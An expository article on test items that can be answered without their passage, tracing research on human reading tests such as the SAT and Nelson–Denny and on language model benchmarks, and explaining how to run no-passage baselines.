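# Test questions that can be answered without the passage: a hidden flaw in language model evaluations

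## What it means for a question to be answerable without its passage

A reading comprehension test gives people a text and asks questions about it. Developers of language models use the same design when they give a model a text, a retrieved document or an image, ask questions about it, and report the share of correct answers. Test-takers can often answer some of the questions correctly without seeing the text, and those answers are not evidence of reading. Liang (2019) recounts in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component* that educational researchers were already writing about this problem in the 1930s. It has since turned up in tests of language models.

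An *item* is one test question together with its answer options, if it has any. In a multiple-choice item, the question is the *stem*, the correct option is the *key* and the wrong options are the *distractors*. The *passage* is the material the item is about. It is usually a text, but in some benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) it is an image. *Chance level* is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options, 50% on a yes/no question and close to zero when test-takers must write the answer themselves.

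A simple check is to give test-takers the items without the passages and compare their scores with chance. If the task requires the passages, Liang explains, nobody should score above chance, because nobody has the information that the answers depend on. A score above chance means that some information came from elsewhere. An item has *passage-independent answerability* if test-takers can answer it correctly without the passage more often than by chance. *Passage dependence* is the degree to which a correct answer requires the passage. Both concern rates, so one lucky answer is not enough to establish either, and both are matters of degree. For example, someone who can rule out two of four options without reading the passage still does not know the answer but has a 50% chance of guessing it.

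*Full-input accuracy*, the figure developers normally publish, is the share of items a model answers correctly when given the passage, question and options. *No-passage accuracy* is the share of the same items it answers correctly when given only the question and options.

### From a score to a claim about reading

Teachers and developers cannot observe comprehension directly, so they infer it from test scores. A teacher infers that a pupil who scores 17 out of 20 understands texts of that sort, and a developer infers much the same about a model that scores 85%. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) states the assumption behind this inference, which is that getting any of the questions right requires reading the passage, understanding it and finding the relevant information in it. For models, the claim is usually about *grounded comprehension*,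 which means getting an answer from the material supplied. For example, a hospital that wants a model to describe a particular patient's X-ray has little use for one that only knows what X-rays usually show.

Psychologists discuss such inferences under the name of construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension, and construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about it. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. One of the two main threats he described is *construct-irrelevant variance*, or score differences caused by something other than the skill tested. It can lower scores, as when a science test is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it. It can also raise them, which Messick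 called construct-irrelevant easiness. His examples include clues in an item's format that let some people answer correctly for the wrong reason, and reading passages that some readers already know well.

Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument, and background knowledge is a difficult case. Liang describes the now common view of reading as an interaction between the text and what the reader already knows, so knowledge also helps people who read the passage. Knowledge becomes a problem when it makes the text unnecessary. The questions may still be a decent test of general knowledge, but the claim that they test reading fails.

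Benchmark authors often don't justify this step from score to claim. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. They recommend, among other things, that a benchmark measure only the intended ability. If a task needs world knowledge that it is not supposed to measure, they advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score. They were worried that models would lose marks for facts they lacked, but the separate test also reveals marks that a model gained from facts it already had.

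### A flawed item and the ways to answer it

Here is an invented passage.

> Marta Oliveira kept nine beehives behind the old railway station. In her first winter there, frost killed four of the colonies. The next November she wrapped the other five hives in straw, and all five colonies lived until spring. Her neighbour, who had laughed at the straw, asked whether she could spare him two bales.

And an item on it:

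Why did Marta wrap her hives in straw?

- A) To feed the bees
- B) To sweeten the honey
- C) To protect the bees from the cold during the winter months
- D) To amuse her neighbour

The correct answer is C. A child who understood the passage will choose it, but so will nearly everyone who has never seen the passage.

Most people would answer the question from *knowledge of the world*. They know that straw keeps things warm and that bees can die of cold. This is probably the most common way to answer without the passage when passages deal with real events. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) examined items on simplified German news articles that most of their annotators had guessed correctly without the text. The main reason was that the items asked about things that were already widely known. Questions about what the text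 reported were harder to guess, because several options could be plausible and only the text showed which were true.

A test-taker who knows nothing about bees still has *cues in the options*. C has eleven words, and the others have four each. Item writers tend to qualify the correct answer until nobody can dispute it, and they spend less effort on the wrong ones. C is also the only sensible answer, so a test-taker can rule out the other three without knowing who Marta is. Liusie and colleagues found a real example in RACE++, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese students. The question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and one of the four options is David.

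Education researchers call skill at using such cues test-wiseness. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes a test of this skill that covered the length of the correct option, umbrella terms (an option broad enough to include the other correct ones) and answers given away by other items. Some cues are much harder to notice. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) give the example of the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, where Paris is by far the most written about. They tested a rule that ignores the question and always picks the option most prevalent in Wikipedia. On their sets of factual exam questions, it scored up to 9% above guessing.

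Models respond to cues of this kind. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, when it saw only the options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models which take images as well as text favor longer options, often despite the evidence in the image. This habit raises scores only on tests where the correct answers tend to be longer, and lowers them where the correct answers are short.

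A high score from the options alone sometimes reflects reasoning rather than shortcuts. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) discuss an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker might pick the can because it is the only drink. Or they might notice that the other three do not degrade, guess that the missing question was about recycling, and answer that. Balepur and colleagues consider the second case far less of a problem, since the test-taker has in effect answered the original question. The distinction helps less for a passage item, because someone who reconstructs the question about Marta from its options still hasn't read the passage about her.

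*Other questions on the same passage* can also supply the answer. Suppose the next item is "How many colonies did frost kill in Marta's first winter?" Its wording gives information that the reader would otherwise need from the passage. When Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had managed without the passages, the students most often said that they had checked for consistency with other questions and pieced together the theme from the whole set. Säuberli and Clematide had three sets of items for each text, but showed annotators only one set in the guessing stage because the options in one set sometimes revealed answers in another. A model can't use other questions in this way if each item is in a separate prompt.

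A model can also answer from *memory of the item itself*. If a worksheet website had published Marta's item with its answer, and a developer had trained a model on that page, the model could produce C like a pupil who has seen the answer sheet. The presence of the test items themselves in a model's training data is called *contamination*. Answering from memory requires no clue in the wording, so it works equally well on a carefully written item.

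The last route uses *regularities shared across a dataset*. If the author of Marta's item wrote five hundred more, the key might begin with "To protect" two times out of three whenever the stem asks why somebody did something. An editor would see nothing wrong with any one of those items, but a model trained on a few hundred of them would learn the pattern and apply it to the rest. An *artifact* is a regularity like this one, which results from how a dataset was made and predicts the answer without the skill being tested.

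The effect can be very large. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-capable model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model was released a year before the benchmark, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The model had learned the patterns common to ReXVQA questions and used clues in the wording of each one.

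### Contamination and easy items

Contamination is only one of the routes above, although people often assume a test has leaked when they hear that a model answered its questions without the passage. Balepur and colleagues' software checks for contamination by searching the web for the item itself, and it does not flag pages that merely contain the knowledge behind the answer. By that rule, a beekeeping manual with a chapter on winter does not contaminate Marta's item, although it makes the item answerable. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested six models on questions about document collections with the documents removed, also counts recalled facts from public documents as contamination. The narrower sense is more useful to someone who has to fix a test, because the remedies differ. Secrecy keeps an item out of the training data and makes the author's habits harder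 to learn, but it does nothing about the straw or option D.

A question can be very easy and still depend wholly on its passage. Take the question "How many hives did Marta wrap in straw?" with the options four, five, six and seven. Anyone who can read the passage finds the answer in seconds, but anyone without it has one chance in four. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions in Spanish about Mexican regulations, reports a real set with this profile. Models scored between 97% and 100% with the relevant text in the prompt and between 16% and 36% without it. The near-perfect scores make the models hard to rank, but they depend much more on the text than on recall.

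A question can also require years of study and still be answerable without its image. Asadi and colleagues found that medical benchmarks, which most people would find difficult, were more answerable without the images than general benchmarks.

### Why models are more exposed than schoolchildren

Liusie and colleagues note as a limitation of their work that an exam may be pitched at a level where its writers can assume candidates lack specific knowledge. An exam for ten-year-olds, for example, can use a topic that few of them know anything about. Benchmark writers can assume very little about what a model doesn't know, because a model has *parametric knowledge*, which comes from training rather than from the prompt. For a large model, this includes much of what people have written in public, quite possibly including the article the passage came from.

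*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with the paragraphs removed. Each answer is a short phrase, so blind guessing almost never succeeds. The smallest ordinary model still got 11% right, and the largest got 40%. Models of the same designs trained on anonymised text stayed below 2%. The largest model had three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

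Models differ from children in more than knowledge. A child sits a given test once, from a sealed paper, but a popular benchmark stays public for years, so a model may have seen its questions in training. A child also meets perhaps a few hundred items by the same authors, while a developer can train a model on a hundred thousand, about the number in the training portion of RACE++. That gives the model more chance to learn patterns in how those authors write questions and answers.

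### Why an ordinary score hides the flaw

Marking does not take into account how an answer was reached. A pupil who picks option C after reading about the frost gets the same point as one who picks it because it is the longest option. If two models both score 80%, one by reading and the other mostly by guessing well, the published scores won't show the difference.

Reading the items is not a reliable way to tell which ones can be guessed. Säuberli and Clematide asked six annotators to rate each item from unusable to perfect, and told them that a good item is answerable only after reading the text. The ratings still showed no clear relation to how guessable the items were. Items written by GPT-4 received the most "perfect" ratings, although they were often easy to guess. Six people is a small panel, but the result is plausible, because it is hard to imagine not having read a passage when it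 is in front of you.

A model's written reasoning is no more reliable as a guide. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with full confidence more than 60% of the time, and their explanations looked just like those they gave for real images.

A *partial-input baseline*, a test run that withholds part of the input, separates the cases. A *context-free baseline* withholds the passage, and its result is the no-passage accuracy. A *choices-only baseline* also withholds the question, leaving only the options. In tasks where a system must judge how two sentences relate, a *hypothesis-only baseline* has a classifier label the pair after seeing only the second sentence.

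## What happened when reading tests were given without their passages

Researchers ran context-free baselines on people decades before anyone ran them on language models. They usually took the questions from a published reading test, and some also gave the complete test to see how much the passages helped. According to Liang, this work was most common in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Scores above chance

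In 1964 Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 comprehension questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would have produced six correct answers on average. According to Liang, the students averaged 8.34. The difference was statistically significant but not large. A student who knew three answers and guessed the other 27 would average about the same.

Tuinman found larger effects in a study published in 1973–74. He tested 9,451 pupils in the fourth, fifth and sixth grades on five major reading tests, with and without the passages, in the largest experiment in Liang's review. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 0.25, but average scores without the passages ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. To reach 0.50 on four-option questions, a pupil would have to know a third of the answers and guess the rest. Tuinman concluded that all five tests had the flaw. The fourth graders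 did best on the questions that didn't need a passage, although they were the youngest and presumably knew the least. Liang suspects that something in the design of the tests was responsible.

A question can also appear not to need its passage because it is too hard. In 1977 Scherich and Hanna tested about 1,600 fourth and sixth graders on the Nelson Reading Skills Test and found items on which having the passage made little difference. They argued that these items were difficult for the pupils. The gap between scores with and without the passage is small for such items, as it is for items that everybody can guess. The scores themselves distinguish the two, because they are low in both conditions for hard items and high in both for guessable ones.

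### Tests for diagnosing reading disorders

Psychologists use some reading tests to diagnose reading disorders, so a misleading score can keep someone from getting help. One of these is the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which children read stories aloud and answer questions about them. Keenan and Betjemann (2006) gave the questions from its third edition to undergraduates without the stories. The undergraduates answered 56 of the 65 questions (86%) correctly more often than chance would predict, and about 16 of them correctly more than 75% of the time.

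Undergraduates know more than children do, so those figures may overstate how much a child could guess. But Keenan and Betjemann also found that children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that people could answer without the story, and worse on the questions that required it. This is more troubling than the 86%, because the test is meant to find children who have trouble understanding what they read, and the questions that didn't require the story made the two groups look more alike.

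The Nelson–Denny Reading Test is one of the few tests with long passages that have norms for adults. When Coleman and colleagues (2010) studied it, the body that runs the American law school admission test used its scores when deciding whether to give a candidate extra time. The researchers gave the questions without the passages to 253 college students, who got between 44% and 47% right. Random guessing would get 20%, since each question has five options. Another 26 students, whom the researchers considered at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder, got 41%.

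In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) gave 115 undergraduates both forms of the test without passages, along with a standard intelligence test and several short reading tests, to see who would do well. The students averaged between 16 and 17 correct answers out of 38 on each form, about double what guessing would give. Their scores were more closely related to verbal comprehension than to the other three parts of the intelligence test. Students who scored above 120 in verbal comprehension, roughly the top tenth of their age group, got 18 or 19 questions right, while those who scored 100 or below got 13 or 14. Reading skill also helped predict the scores after the researchers accounted for verbal comprehension.

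A quarter of the students in that sample had previously been diagnosed with a learning disability, and they did about as well as the others. Ready and colleagues worry that the test may therefore miss reading problems in bright, well-educated people, who can make up for poor reading with what they already know. They also raise the opposite possibility, that the test is less valid for weak readers because they have more reason to rely on what they know. Ready and colleagues never gave their students the complete test, so they can't tell from their data which is right.

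Lee, Godwin and Drieghe take a more favourable view of the Nelson–Denny in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*. They argue that the test must measure more than general knowledge, because people score only 44% to 47% without the passages. This is reasonable, since someone who scores 80% on the complete test probably got many of the extra answers from the passages. They also tracked the eye movements of 91 university students who were reading for harder and easier comprehension questions. Students with high Nelson–Denny scores kept speeding up as the session went on, while those with low scores reached a limit, even when the questions were easy. Comprehension scores on the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test did not explain similar patterns. So Nelson–Denny scores do contain information about how people read, even though people can answer many of the questions without the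 passages.

Some test publishers try to solve the problem by removing the answer options. PAR, which sells the current edition of the Gray test, says that its open-ended format "ensures that the items are passage-dependent". Open-ended questions remove any clues in the options, but test-takers can still use what they already know and what the wording of the question reveals. Roy-Charland and colleagues (2017) gave 39 undergraduates two multiple-choice tests and the open-ended Wechsler test without the passages. Liang reports that the students beat chance on both kinds of test. Beating chance means less when the questions are open-ended, because chance is close to zero and a few obvious answers are enough to beat it. Still, the result contradicts the claim that an open-ended format ensures passage dependence. A publisher would have to try the questions without the passages to find out whether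 they depend on them.

### Stories, school subjects and foreign languages

How well readers can answer questions without the passage depends heavily on what the passage is about. In *Not Read, but Nevertheless Solved?*, Sparfeldt, Kimmel and colleagues (2012) gave three versions of a test to 764 children, using material from PIRLS, an international reading survey of fourth graders. One version had the texts, questions and options, one had only the questions and options, and one had only the options. Children who saw the questions without the text beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. Children who saw only the options did not beat chance on any of the texts.

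The children couldn't pick out the correct answers from the options alone, as they could have if those answers had been noticeably longer or more careful than the wrong ones. The clues in the informational set must therefore have come from the questions, or from the way the questions fitted the options. A child who knows something about a subject can use that knowledge to answer a question about it, but has no way of knowing what an invented character did next.

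Liang found a similar pattern in an English exam from Guangdong province in China, using 343 eleventh-grade pupils at two schools. The pupils scored significantly higher with the passages than without them on both narratives and expository texts, which explain or inform, but questions about narratives depended more on the passage. Results also varied within the Nelson–Denny, where Ready and colleagues found that their students correctly answered 54% to 55% of the science questions without the passages, but only 29% to 32% of the humanities questions. The test's passages came from high school and college texts. Ready and colleagues suggest that science courses differ less from school to school than humanities courses do, so more students had already met the science content.

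Using fiction passages is a partial remedy at best. A model can guess the ending of a predictable story, and question writers can still put clues in the answer options. But a test of mostly science and history passages needs a no-passage check more urgently than one made up of unfamiliar stories.

Tests for people learning English tend to have less of this flaw. In Cheng and Gao (2002), 205 second-year students in China took the College English Test with or without its passages, and those without them scored significantly lower. Connor and Read tested 30 native and 30 non-native speakers on the Michigan Test of English Language Proficiency, giving half of them no passages. Only two of the test's items depended very little on the passage. Liang concludes that the flaw is mainly a problem in tests for native speakers.

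One study in Liang's review does not fit. Perkins and Jones (1985) gave two reading tests to 44 foreign undergraduates, first without the passages and then with them. Without the passages, the students' performance was only 25% lower on one test and 13% lower on the other. Even these figures may be too high, because the students had already seen the questions by the time they got the passages, and that practice may have helped them.

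A plausible reason for the general pattern is that the clues are in English, and a learner who doesn't know the words in a question can't use it to guess what the passage said. If so, the same test could depend heavily on its passages for beginners and much less for fluent readers. Measured passage dependence would then depend on who took the test as well as on the test itself, and a result from one group would not necessarily hold for a more able group.

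### The dispute over the SAT

The longest argument about what no-passage scores mean concerned the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance without the passages (*Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, 1990). Liang describes a comparison among 61 students under three conditions: with the passages, without them, and without them after 15 minutes of coaching. The coaching made no significant difference.

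Pyrczak had got a similar result from coaching in 1974. He gave 71 high school students questions about the main ideas of passages they hadn't seen. He told half of them that the correct option is often the most general one, and showed them an example. The hint didn't help significantly, yet 64 of the 71 students scored above chance. The students may have already learned such tricks at school, as Liang suggests, or they may not have been relying on tricks that can be taught in a few minutes.

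Scores above chance had already been reported by 1990. Katz and colleagues' paper was controversial because of two correlations. Students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be the ones that test-takers found hard on the real exam. If the passages had been decisive, removing them should have disrupted the rankings of both students and questions. Good readers would have lost their advantage, and questions that were hard because of a difficult paragraph would have become no harder than the others. The rankings partly survived, so Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the task depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

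SAT questions came in sets, so a student could use one question to answer another. In 1991, Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager tested whether this explained how students could answer without the passage, using 126 undergraduates and a collection of main-idea questions. Some students got the questions in a shuffled order, meant to stop them from using related questions. These students did about as well as those who got the normal order, and both groups beat chance.

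Powers and Wilson gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions of the kind planned for the revised SAT of 1994, without the passages, and asked how they chose their answers. The strategies that the students mentioned most, comparing the questions with each other and working out the theme, were also the most successful on individual questions. A later version of the study, *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages* (Powers and Leung, 1995), describes the other strategies as "less construct-relevant", meaning that they have less to do with the skill the test is for.

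Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared their 350 students, who had no passages, with 10,000 others who had taken the new test in trials. The students without passages did worse, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. That is not very large for a maximum, but the 350 were a verbally able group. If the 10,000 were a more ordinary mix, the comparison understates how much the passages helped. Researchers prefer to assign people to the two conditions at random because a fair estimate needs groups of equal ability.

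The most direct reply to Katz came from two researchers at Educational Testing Service, the organisation that administered the SAT. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994) studied the difficulty of the questions instead of people's scores. They took reading questions from the SAT and other entrance exams and tried to predict how difficult each one was from 65 measurable features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question. They reasoned that the passages could not affect difficulty if test-takers were ignoring them. Features of the passages explained a good deal of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while features of the questions explained little. Freedle and Kostin concluded that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated.

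Katz and colleagues replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), where they restated their evidence and wrote that the Freedle and Kostin method depends on the assumption that the 19 question features measure whatever helps people answer without the passage. But counting the words or negatives in a question doesn't measure what a student knows about its subject, or how much the next question reveals. An analysis that omits those things will find that non-passage factors matter little, whether or not they do.

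There are other reasons to doubt that the regressions answered Katz. The 46 available passage features had more chances to predict difficulty than the 19 question features. Passage features may also reflect the passage's subject. A passage about an obscure theory is likely to be abstract and to have hard questions, and those questions would also be hard for somebody who never saw the passage. Researchers could check this by running the same analysis on how hard the questions are for people who aren't given the passages. If the passage features still predicted difficulty, they could not be evidence of reading.

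Even a perfect regression would not refute the original finding. Suppose half of all students can answer every question on a test without the passages, and the other half have to read them. Difficult passages will make some questions harder for the students who read, and features of the passages will predict which ones, but half the students still won't need to read. Freedle and Kostin had good evidence that passages affect performance, which is compatible with what Katz and colleagues found, but much weaker evidence about how many correct answers didn't come from the passages.

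Freedle and Kostin used the same approach in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, this time on 337 listening questions about 69 short talks from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. They could explain at least 33% of the variation in difficulty, mostly from features of the talks and of the relation between the talks and the questions. They make their standard of proof explicit by distinguishing levels of validity. The lowest level requires the text to have some significant effect on difficulty, which is very easy to achieve, and a higher one requires the text to matter more than the question does. One of the relations they discuss is the number of words that an option shares with the talk, which people might use to choose an answer. Somebody who picks the option with the most words from the talk has attended to the text without necessarily understanding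 it.

Freedle and Kostin made their most interesting argument in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), which reanalysed several earlier studies and added new data. They found that people guessed a larger share of the questions correctly when there were more questions about the same missing passage. In larger sets, a question's difficulty without the passage was also more closely related to its difficulty with the passage. They explain both results by a search for coherence. People who have a passage try to work out what it is about and how its parts fit together, and people who have only the questions do the same with the questions. On this account, Katz's correlations arose because students used a similar skill in both conditions, and the SAT was probably a valid reading test after all.

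Freedle and Kostin's data suggest that related questions raise scores, and the shuffling experiment suggests that students can beat chance on main-idea questions without them. Both can be true if related questions are only one source of help.

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999), Katz, Johnson and Pohl gave two parallel forms of the revised exam with and without the passages. Students without passages again did much better than chance, their scores again correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores, and more than 60% of the questions were flawed. According to Liang, Katz and colleagues concluded from a regression that the results were due to outside knowledge, in which they included knowledge of the subject, general knowledge of the world and skill at multiple-choice tests.

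Powers and Leung's students had mentioned reasoning far more than background knowledge. Neither study settles the matter. A questionnaire records only the strategies people notice themselves using, and someone who rejects an absurd option may not think of that as using knowledge. Katz's category is broad enough to include some of what Powers and Leung would call reasoning.

### Whether rebuilding the passage counts as reading

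The dispute is about what students are doing when they work out a missing passage from its questions. The task clearly resembles reading, because they have to understand several short pieces of text, notice what these have in common, form an idea of the whole and test each option against it. Powers (1995) calls it verbal reasoning in his title, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*. He found that male and female students approached it in much the same way and did about equally well.

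*Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text* (Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards, 2014) provides the best evidence that the resemblance is more than superficial. The researchers gave German reading questions to 366 students with and without the text, and confirmed an earlier finding that students could solve such questions without it. When students had the text, their answers reflected both general verbal ability and the processes used to build a coherent understanding of a text. Their answers without the text reflected similar processes. So the questions measured something specific to reading, and to some extent they still did so without the passage. But the measurement became less reliable as students were given less of the text.

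Marta's questions from the previous section, which mention frost, dead colonies and straw, show the difference between the two tasks. A student who sees only those questions can infer that the passage is about protecting bees from the cold, and will probably guess correctly that the wrapped hives survived. If the passage had said that damp straw killed all five colonies, the same inference would have produced the wrong answer, and only someone who had read the passage would know. Rebuilding a passage from its questions works as long as the passage says what one would expect, but people often read because they don't know what a text will say.

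Rebuilding the passage also relies on information that exists only in a test, because the question writers had read the passage and put some of its content into the questions. Freedle and Kostin themselves say that pooling this information improves guessing "artificially". Outside an exam, people who need to know what a contract says aren't given well-informed questions about it in place of the contract.

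Students who rebuild the missing passage from the questions are using a reading skill, though on the wrong text. Freedle and Kostin's argument therefore gives a college some reason to be reassured if it wants to know whether applicants reason well with written language. But a score is still poor evidence that a student understood these passages, and anyone who wants to measure that should count answers reached by rebuilding as a flaw, however clever they are.

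The SAT no longer gives students much opportunity to work out a passage's theme from the other questions about it. According to *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026), the paper exam had nine passages of 400 to 750 words with several questions each, while the digital exam has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words with one question each. The College Board, which owns the exam, made the change to suit adaptive testing on computers.

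About 90,000 students took the paper exam in autumn 2023 and the digital one the following spring. Their reading and writing scores correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.89 a year earlier for students who took the paper exam both times. If using neighbouring questions had strongly affected who got high scores, the correlation might have dropped more. This evidence is indirect at best, since the students had the passages in both versions and most presumably read them. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of subject knowledge, which helps with a short passage as much as with a long one.

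### Whether the flaw changes who does well

A test with many guessable questions can still rank people roughly correctly if those who guess well also read well. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, looked for signs of this in a standard American achievement test. He gave its 60 reading questions to 71 fifth graders without the passages, and combined the results with data from a much larger study in which pupils had taken the test normally. From these data he ranked the questions by how much they depended on the passage, using several indices that gave very similar rankings. He then compared pupils' scores on subtests made from the more and the less dependent questions.

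Pupils who did well on one kind of question tended strongly to do well on the other, and this held for each of the groups Hastings defined by race and sex. He had wanted to know whether guessable questions put some cultural groups at a disadvantage, because they might reward knowledge those groups were less likely to have. He concluded that such questions were probably not a main cause of bias in this test.

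The result is reassuring for someone who wants to rank a large number of ordinary pupils, but Hastings could only separate questions that depended more on the passage from those that depended less. If pupils could partly guess the more dependent questions too, the subtests would correlate for that reason. A strong correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high. If guessing added ten points to everyone's score, the ranking would stay the same.

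Among pupils in general, those who know more words and facts also tend to be better readers, so it may matter little which of these a question measures. That correlation can fail for children with a reading disability, whose reading has fallen behind their other abilities. In Keenan and Betjemann's study, these children did about as well as their peers on the guessable questions but worse on the others. A test can therefore rank a whole school year tolerably well and still fail for the pupils whose scores matter most to a clinician.

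Researchers have long known that some reading test questions can be answered without the passage, but test developers don't routinely check for this. According to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, the strongest evidence comes from large field tests in which people answer the questions both with and without the passages. Such field tests are hard to organise for every new set of questions. The paper proposes an easier, admittedly crude substitute, having large language models answer the questions without the passages, and tries it on 79 PIRLS questions about 12 texts. A model that knows far more than a fourth grader may correctly answer questions that no child could guess, so its results can overstate the flaw in a test for children, but this objection doesn't apply to tests meant for language models.

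## Running a language model without the passage

Testing a language model without the passage takes far less effort than giving a class of pupils the same test twice. Anyone who can run a model on a benchmark can delete the passage from each prompt, run the model again and compare its accuracy with chance. But the result can depend heavily on the prompt. On one set of questions, the same model got 0% with one prompt and 67% with another.

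### What to take out

Evaluators usually remove the whole passage and keep the model version, settings, question and options the same as in the ordinary run. If anything else changes, the difference in scores may not be due to the passage. Instructions that refer to "the text above" are an exception, since they make no sense without the passage.

A headline, caption or file name left in the prompt may contain the answer, as may a worked example about the same passage. Each question also needs its own prompt, because other questions about a passage can reveal what it said.

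Web search has to be off too, because a model with a search tool can find the missing passage, or another page with the same facts. In *From Crawled to Published* (2026), Chen, Bilal and colleagues ran gpt-5-mini without giving it any documents. On BrowseComp+, a set of obscure puzzles about public web pages, it answered none of the questions from memory and 39% with web search. On KILT-HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia, it got 67% from memory and 83% with search.

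Before large language models became common, researchers tested smaller, specially trained models with part of the input removed. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models often did surprisingly well on popular datasets when given only the question or only the passage. Removing just part of the passage shows how much of it a test-taker needs. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, gave a model a growing share of each passage, in steps of 10%. Its accuracy on written passages rose fairly steadily, which suggests that the necessary information was spread throughout the text.

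Raina and colleagues got different results on 200 speeches for or against a controversial proposal, where the model had to identify the speaker's side. Accuracy jumped early and then levelled off. The model reached 64.5% accuracy with the first fifth of a speech but only 52.5% with the last fifth, barely better than a coin flip. Speakers apparently state their position near the start. However, the researchers cut off each speech at about half the average length, so their "last fifth" often came from the middle.

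Each topic had as many speeches for as against, so a model that was given only the topic could not tell which side a speech took, and it scored exactly 50%, the same as chance. A few items like this are a good test of the setup, because a score clearly above chance on them means that the model is still receiving some of the passage.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed a chosen piece instead of a percentage. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In a puzzle about Pali, for example, only one example sentence contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. From each puzzle, they deleted the example that the most questions depended on in this way. In 46 puzzles, this removed a word needed to answer at least one question.

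Average scores fell only slightly, from 75% to 70% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models tested. This isn't surprising, because most questions in each puzzle didn't need the missing example. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version with a missing example as on the original, although it had separately classified that version as unsolvable. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%.

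Some of this may be luck, since each model had one attempt at each version. Fourteen of the 21 were ties, which also happen when a model gets the affected question wrong both times. A model may also reconstruct a missing word from related words in other examples. Still, the method identifies questions whose evidence is gone, and a correct answer to one of those is hard to attribute to reading. The method only works when someone can identify which part of the text each question depends on. For most benchmarks, starting by removing the whole passage is more practical.

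Researchers can also replace the passage with an unrelated one. This keeps the prompt's usual format, which helps if a model would otherwise ask for the missing passage. But suppose the question is why Marta wrapped her hives in straw, and the passage is an article about tram fares. The model may reply that the article doesn't mention Marta, or it may search the article for clues and choose a worse answer than it would have guessed without it. Either response would lower the score without showing that the question needs its original passage. An article about beekeeping would be even worse, because it might contain the answer. Swapped passages are therefore more useful in an extra run than as the baseline.

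### Models, samples and the order of the options

One model may be able to answer an item without the passage that another can't, so the check has to be run on the model whose score is in question. Someone building a new benchmark doesn't know which models people will use it on, so they should run the check on several models from different developers, including the strongest available.

The order of the options matters because both models and test writers may favour certain positions. If C is the correct answer to 35% of the items, a model that always chooses C scores 35% without knowing anything. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models arrive at answers, showed each item's four options in all four rotations, so that each option appeared once in each position. A model that always chooses C then scores exactly 25%. Some items can't be rotated, such as those with the option "both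 A and B".

Rotating the options doesn't rule out lucky answers. If a model always picks the longest option, and length is unrelated to correctness, it will pick the same option in all four rotations, and that option will be correct on about a quarter of the items. Twenty more attempts would give the same result, because repetition only measures how consistent the model is. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, about 250 would appear to be answerable without the passage even if none were.

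It is risky to judge an item flawed because one model answered it without the passage. Säuberli and Clematide reported results only for whole sets of items, partly because one model can't represent the variety of answers that people give. They suggest using several models or varying the prompt. Using several models is probably better, although models trained on much the same text may share preferences.

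When a model's answers vary between attempts, averaging five runs gives a steadier score than a single run, but it can't make up for a small number of items. With 100 four-option items, blind guessing will usually score between about 17% and 34%, so a score of 32% is weak evidence of anything beyond guessing. With 1,000 items, the range is about 22% to 28%.

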